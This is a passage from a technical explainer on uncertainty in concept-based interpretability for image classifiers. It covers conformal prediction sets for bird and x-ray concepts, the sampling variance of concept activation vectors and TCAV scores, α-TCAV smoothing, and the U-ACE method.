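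A variant lets the user limit the average size of the sets instead of fixing the error rates. It uses *e-values*, non-negative scores whose expected value for the correct answer is at most 1, so the correct answer's score exceeds 1/β with probability at most β. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, so the method doesn't have to divide the permitted error among the concepts.

For the chest x-rays, the sets were limited to two grades and five lists. They averaged 1.80 grades and 3.57 lists, with coverage of 91% and 89%. The paper compares this coverage with targets of 82% and 77%, but those targets apply to each set before revision. The paper's theorem guarantees only about 59% coverage for the revised sets.

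### An average over images like the calibration images

The 90% is an average over images, not the probability that the set for this bird is right. If the legs are hidden in one photograph in ten, the sets for "grey legs" could be right for 95% of the birds with visible legs and only 45% of the others. Rare concepts are even easier to miss. If 10% of birds have yellow crowns, a model that outputs {absent} for every photograph reaches 90% coverage while missing every yellow crown.

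Setting one threshold from calibration images with yellow crowns and another from those without would guarantee the chosen rate in both groups. The same approach works for visible and hidden legs if someone can tell which group a new photograph belongs to. Other scores are designed to make coverage more even across easy and difficult images, without guaranteeing it for each one. In experiments by Norrenbrock and colleagues, one such score produced sets averaging 11.3 bird species at an error rate of 5%, compared with 2.41 for the usual score.

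The coverage guarantee also averages over possible sets of calibration images. With 99 calibration images, the long-run coverage for a single set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points.

The guarantee doesn't extend to images unlike those used for calibration, such as photographs from another country or x-rays from another hospital. The sets don't necessarily get larger for such images, so the reader may get no warning. If the model gives an unfamiliar juvenile bird a probability of 0.95 for the wrong leg colour, the set will usually contain only that colour. CLPC can produce an empty set for an unusual combination of concepts, but not for an unfamiliar bird whose concept scores match those of a known species.

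### Coverage of a label that may be wrong

Conformal prediction's statistical guarantee applies to the recorded label, whether or not the image shows the evidence for it. In CUB, the recorded leg colour is the one listed for the species, even if leaves hide the bird's legs. A model that recognises the species can therefore output a set containing only that colour, and the set counts as a success.

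The class-level labels match the workers' answers on only about 82% of pairs. Sets that each contain one answer and match the class-level labels on 90% of pairs could therefore match the workers' answers on between 72% and 92% of pairs.

Relabeling just the calibration images more carefully would change what the guarantee covers, with no need to retrain the model. However, the sets might become much larger. Suppose the model gives the new label a probability of 0.01 or less on 18% of the calibration images. With an allowed error rate of 10%, the threshold is then at least 0.99, and every concept with a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 gets both answers. For hidden legs, the calibration labels could include "not visible" as a third answer, but the model would then need an output for it.

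## Uncertainty in concept directions estimated from a trained network

Most image classifiers have no output for a concept such as "yellow crown", so they give no concept probability to calibrate or turn into a prediction set. A researcher can still look for the concept inside the network by using example images to estimate a direction for it, called a concept activation vector (CAV). A different set of examples would give a somewhat different direction, so the concept activation has a sampling error even when the crown is clearly visible.

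### From example images to a TCAV score

To estimate a CAV for "yellow crown", a researcher collects n photographs of yellow crowns and N random photographs from the training set, then runs them through the network up to the chosen layer to get a list of activations, h, for each photograph. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The CAV, v, is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the yellow crowns. A simpler method, *difference of means*, computes v by subtracting the average activations of the random photographs from those of the concept photographs. The concept activation of a new photograph is the dot product h · v.

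TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", is a method from 2018 that uses this vector to measure whether a concept matters for a class. For every photograph of species A, it computes the sensitivity

S = ∇g(h) · v,

where g is the rest of the network, from the chosen layer to the score for species A. S is positive if a small step along v raises that score. The TCAV score is the share of species A's photographs for which S is positive. A score near 1 means that the concept nearly always favours the species, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

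Suppose the layer has only two units and the activations for the yellow-crowned photographs average (3, 1). One set of random photographs averages (1, 1), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Another set averages (1.2, 0.6), so the difference is (1.8, 0.4). For a photograph with activations (2, −1), switching from the first random set to the second lowers the concept activation from 4 to 3.2. If the gradient there is (0.1, −1), S changes from 0.2 to −0.22, and the photograph no longer counts towards the TCAV score.

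### How quickly the vector settles

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measure this instability by the *total variance*, the sum of the variances of the vector's entries over repeated random samples:

Var(v) = Σ_j Var(v_j).

The total variance is zero only if every sample gives the same vector. It also depends on the vector's length, since doubling every entry quadruples the variance without changing the direction.

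When logistic regression is used to estimate a CAV from N random images, the estimate v_N approaches a limit v_∞ as N grows. The scaled error √N(v_N − v_∞) provably approaches a Gaussian with a fixed covariance, so the total variance of v_N falls in proportion to 1/N. Using ten times as many random images therefore reduces the standard deviation to about a third.

The proof keeps the concept images fixed and makes four assumptions. In activation space, there must be random images in every direction from the average concept image. The classifier's intercept must fall at a suitable rate as the random images come to outnumber the concept images. The vector must converge to a fixed limit, and extreme activations must be rare. Since the proof assumes that the vector converges, the theorem's main contribution is the rate of convergence.

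Wenkmann and Garreau varied N from 10 to 300 and computed 50 vectors at each value. For images, they used the patterns "striped", "zigzagged" and "dotted" in ResNet-50, a standard image network, and fitted the curve a/N + b to the total variance. The table gives the values of the fitted curves for one layer. The last row is for concept regions, which replace the straight boundary with a curved one.

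| Method | Total variance, 10 random images | Total variance, 300 random images |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Difference of means | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Concept regions | 0.35 | 0.03 |

If the variance were proportional to 1/N, it would fall by a factor of 30. It falls by a factor of about 21 for difference of means, which is fairly close, but by only 7 for logistic regression and 1.6 for the support vector machine, the default in the original TCAV code. The constant b accounts for most of the remaining variance with both classifiers. The theory doesn't predict this constant, which may come from random steps in fitting the classifier that more images don't remove.

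Unlike the vector's variance, the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then levelled off. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to photographs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector reverses its sign. Averaging over many photographs doesn't cancel these reversals, because all the photographs share one vector and their signs can flip together.

The variability of TCAV scores depends on the setting. With 300 random images, the fitted variance for the three patterns in ResNet-50 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.04 in the score. For groups of adjectives in one layer of a text classifier, the standard deviation was about 0.15, enough to move a score from 0.65 to 0.5.

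### One large sample or several small ones

The original TCAV paper recommended repeating the analysis with different random images and averaging the scores. Wenkmann and Garreau tested this by dividing 2,000 random images into s separate sets, computing a vector and a TCAV score from each, and averaging the s scores. The variance of the average fell roughly in proportion to 1/s.

They therefore recommend putting all the random images into one sample and using difference of means when the goal is a stable direction, for example to remove a bias from the network. They cite difference of means as about 46 times faster than logistic regression. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend using several smaller samples.

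*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said et al., 2026) disputes the second recommendation. Smaller samples give noisier vectors, which pull the expected score towards 0.5. If a photograph's true sensitivity is two standard errors above zero with the full sample, a single vector gives it the right sign with probability 0.98. With a fifth of the images, the standard error is √5 times as large and the probability drops to 0.81. Averaging five such runs makes the score less variable, but its expected value stays at 0.81.

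### α-TCAV: replacing the sign count

Schnoor and colleagues trace the instability to a jump in the original score, to which a photograph contributes 0 if its sensitivity is slightly negative and 1 if it is slightly positive. They model the estimated sensitivity as a Gaussian around its true value, with a variance inversely proportional to the sample size. If the true value is exactly zero, the photograph contributes 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the variance of its contribution stays at 0.25 however large the sample is. If the true value is close to zero but not equal to it, a large enough sample reliably gives the correct sign.

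α-TCAV replaces the jump with the smooth curve Φ(αS). Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero, and α sets how steep the rise is. A very large α restores the original score, while an α near zero gives every photograph 0.5.

The right steepness depends on how uncertain each sensitivity is. The method estimates the covariance matrix of the CAV once and uses the gradient at each photograph i to compute the standard deviation τ_i of its sensitivity S_i. The score for a class with m photographs is then

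(1/m) Σ_i Φ(κS_i/τ_i).

With κ = 1, each term is the probability that the photograph's true sensitivity is positive, given the estimate and no prior preference for any value. With κ = 1/√(s − 1), the score needs only one vector but has the same expected value as the average over s smaller samples. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is no larger than that of the average if the Gaussian model holds and the covariance is known.

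A photograph whose sensitivity is half a standard deviation above zero counts as 1 in the original score. In α-TCAV, it counts as 0.69 with κ = 1 and as 0.60 with the setting that matches five samples. At three standard deviations above zero, the α-TCAV values are 0.999 and 0.93.

Smoothing doesn't make the score for an exactly neutral photograph converge. For such a photograph, S_i/τ_i has a standard deviation of 1 at any sample size, so with κ = 1 the term is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 0.083, a third of the original 0.25, but more images don't reduce it further. The setting for five samples gives a variance of 0.032, compared with 0.05 for averaging five runs.

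Schnoor and colleagues used ten attributes and ten species from CUB, and a fixed ResNet-18 network with a newly trained final part. They drew 250 samples at each of three sizes, from 40 to 400 images. The original score varied most from sample to sample, and the version matched to five samples varied least and stayed close to the average of five actual runs. The order of the concepts hardly changed, so smoothing adds little for someone who only wants to know which concepts matter most.

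Even a perfectly stable class score of 0.5 can mean two things. The concept may clearly favour the species in half of the photographs and clearly count against it in the rest, or its effect may be uncertain in all of them. The individual terms would distinguish these cases, which have the same average.

### U-ACE: carrying activation errors into an explanation

TCAV scores each concept separately. Other methods fit a linear model that predicts the network's class scores from many concept activations at once, and use the weights to measure each concept's importance. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* identifies two sources of noise in these explanations. A concept may be missing from the images used for the explanation, so they provide no basis for estimating its importance. Or its activations may be unreliable, because the network's layer doesn't encode the concept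 or because the images don't show it clearly.

The paper's method, U-ACE, starts from the CLIP similarity between an image and a phrase such as "yellow crown". This similarity is cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two CLIP vectors. U-ACE then looks for the direction in the network's layer that best reproduces CLIP's scores across all the images, and expresses the quality of the fit as cos δ, which is 1 if the fit is perfect. The concept activation m and its error s are

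m = cos θ cos δ, s = sin θ sin δ.

For a similarity of 0.25, a good fit of 0.95 gives 0.24 ± 0.30, and a poor fit of 0.5 gives 0.13 ± 0.84.

s is meant to reflect both unclear images and concepts that the layer doesn't encode, but the formula's output changes little from image to image. As the similarity rises from 0.15 to 0.30, a plausible range for CLIP, sin θ falls only from 0.99 to 0.95. For positive similarities, ranking photographs by their error also exactly reverses their ranking by similarity, so a photograph with no bird in it would count as more uncertain than one with a blurred yellow crown.

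U-ACE averages the errors over all images, which gives one value ε_k per concept, and uses it to set a Gaussian prior on that concept's weight. The prior is centred on zero and is narrower for concepts with larger errors. After fitting, the weights have a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ and mean μ:

Σ⁻¹ = βCCᵀ + λ⁻¹ diag(ε₁², …, ε_K²), μ = βΣCY.

C contains the concept activations and Y the network's scores for one class. The method chooses β and λ from the data to balance the fit against the prior. If an ordinary fit to a single concept gives a weight of 0.6, the prior might reduce it to 0.5. If the error were three times as large, the penalty would be nine times as large and the weight would be 0.21 instead. U-ACE then ranks concepts by the weight's mean divided by its standard deviation.

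This shrinkage matters most when the list contains many irrelevant concepts. Each one has a small chance of getting a large weight by accident. If that chance is 1%, a single relevant concept listed with 100 irrelevant ones has a 37% chance of ranking first. In an experiment with pictures of cars and planes, as many as 50 animal names were added to a list of twelve relevant concepts. U-ACE kept the relevant concepts near the top, while O-CBM and Y-CBM, two linear methods without error estimates, ranked them lower as the list grew.

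A concept list can also contain no useful concepts. In another test, the network separated red and green images from blue and white ones, but the only concepts listed were phrases such as "red or blue", which apply to both classes. Y-CBM gave these concepts weights between −75.4 and 21.9, and U-ACE gave them weights of at most 0.1.

A more realistic test used 730 concepts and two image collections, ADE20K and PASCAL, to explain a scene classifier. The reference was a linear model fitted to human concept labels. The table gives average differences in importance rank on a scale from 0 to 1, so lower values mean closer agreement with the reference.

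| Comparison | TCAV | O-CBM | Y-CBM | U-ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the reference, ADE20K | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| With the reference, PASCAL | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Between ADE20K and PASCAL | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

Part of this lead comes simply from shrinking the weights. With a stronger general penalty, O-CBM came within 0.12 and 0.11 of the reference, though its explanations then differed by 0.46 between the two collections. The reference also differed between them, by 0.41, so a small difference in the last row doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

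On CUB, TCAV did better than U-ACE. Its ten most important concepts for a species included on average 1.68 of the reference's ten, compared with 1.34 for U-ACE. Two random lists of ten from 112 concepts would share 0.89 on average, so neither method came close to the reference. TCAV had the advantage of human-labelled concept examples, which U-ACE doesn't use. U-ACE also takes CLIP's scores as given, and the paper notes that it leaves out uncertainty from CLIP's own lack of knowledge.

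The two 2026 studies of CAVs have since worked out in more detail the sampling error of a direction estimated from example images. α-TCAV keeps a separate standard deviation for each photograph, whereas U-ACE averages the errors for each concept. Neither 2026 study deals with errors in CLIP's scores.

### Regions instead of directions

All these methods assume that a concept corresponds to one direction. Lee and colleagues argue that this assumption is too simple for large networks, where a concept's activations can spread out, overlap with those of other concepts or split into separate groups. They recommend modeling concepts as regions or distributions, which can represent all three patterns.

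Suppose the photographs with grey legs form two equal groups in activation space, gulls around (3, 1) and songbirds around (−3, 1), while random photographs average (0, 0). The difference of means is (0, 1). More images would make this estimate precise, but a photograph at (0, 1), which belongs to neither group, would have the same activation along this direction as a typical gull. Representing the concept as a region with two separate parts could exclude that photograph.

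In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, a support vector machine finds the regions using a *kernel*, a measure of similarity between examples that allows curved boundaries. A curved boundary can fit accidental features of the examples more easily than a straight one. The regions became more stable as the number of random images grew, but the computing time rose with the square of that number.

As in the Conceptual VAE, the width of a region reflects how varied the concept is, not how uncertain we are about where the region's edge lies. Repeated samples of example images can reveal that uncertainty.

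### A precise estimate of the wrong direction

More random images bring the CAV closer to its limit, but the limit depends on the concept images. For difference of means, Schnoor and colleagues give the covariance as

Cov(v) = Σ_random/N + Σ_concept/n,

where the two matrices describe how much individual random and concept images vary. With 50 concept images, equal variation in both groups and a total variance of 1 at N = 50, increasing N to 500 lowers the variance to 0.55, and no number of random images can bring it below 0.5. An error bar obtained by redrawing only the random images leaves out this second half.

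Redrawing the concept images as well would capture the variation due to the choice of images, but would not show that the direction represents the concept. If most of the yellow-crowned birds in the examples are small warblers among leaves, the direction may partly represent small birds or foliage. Every new sample from the same source has the same bias, so the estimates are similar to one another, much as several networks can all predict "grey legs" because they all detect the beak.

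Schnoor and colleagues measured this effect on CUB by comparing two reference directions. The first was the difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it. The second was the same difference taken within each species and then averaged over species, so it depended less on which species have the attribute. The share of photographs with positive sensitivity could differ considerably between the two. As the samples grew, the variance of the scores fell, but some of the smoothed scores moved slightly further from the value for the second direction. The probabilities from α-TCAV with κ = 1 were best calibrated against the first direction and less so against the second.

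Agreement between repeated estimates is also a poor guide to how well a network represents a concept. *Estimation of Concept Explanations Should be Uncertainty Aware* estimated directions for 215 concepts 100 times each, with different seeds and data splits. It then compared the spread of each concept's activations with the error rate of a classifier trained on human labels for that concept. The similarity between the two was −0.13, where 1 is perfect agreement. None of the ten concepts with the smallest spread was among the ten with the lowest error rates. U-ACE's error measure had a higher similarity, 0.36, but identified only two of those ten.

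Estimating a species-balanced direction requires birds with and without the attribute in the same species. The standard class-level CUB labels contain no such pairs, so the comparison must use the workers' noisier answers for individual photographs. Averaging over many birds reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't help if workers tend to overlook yellow crowns in dark photographs, because the direction for "yellow crown" would then partly represent good lighting.
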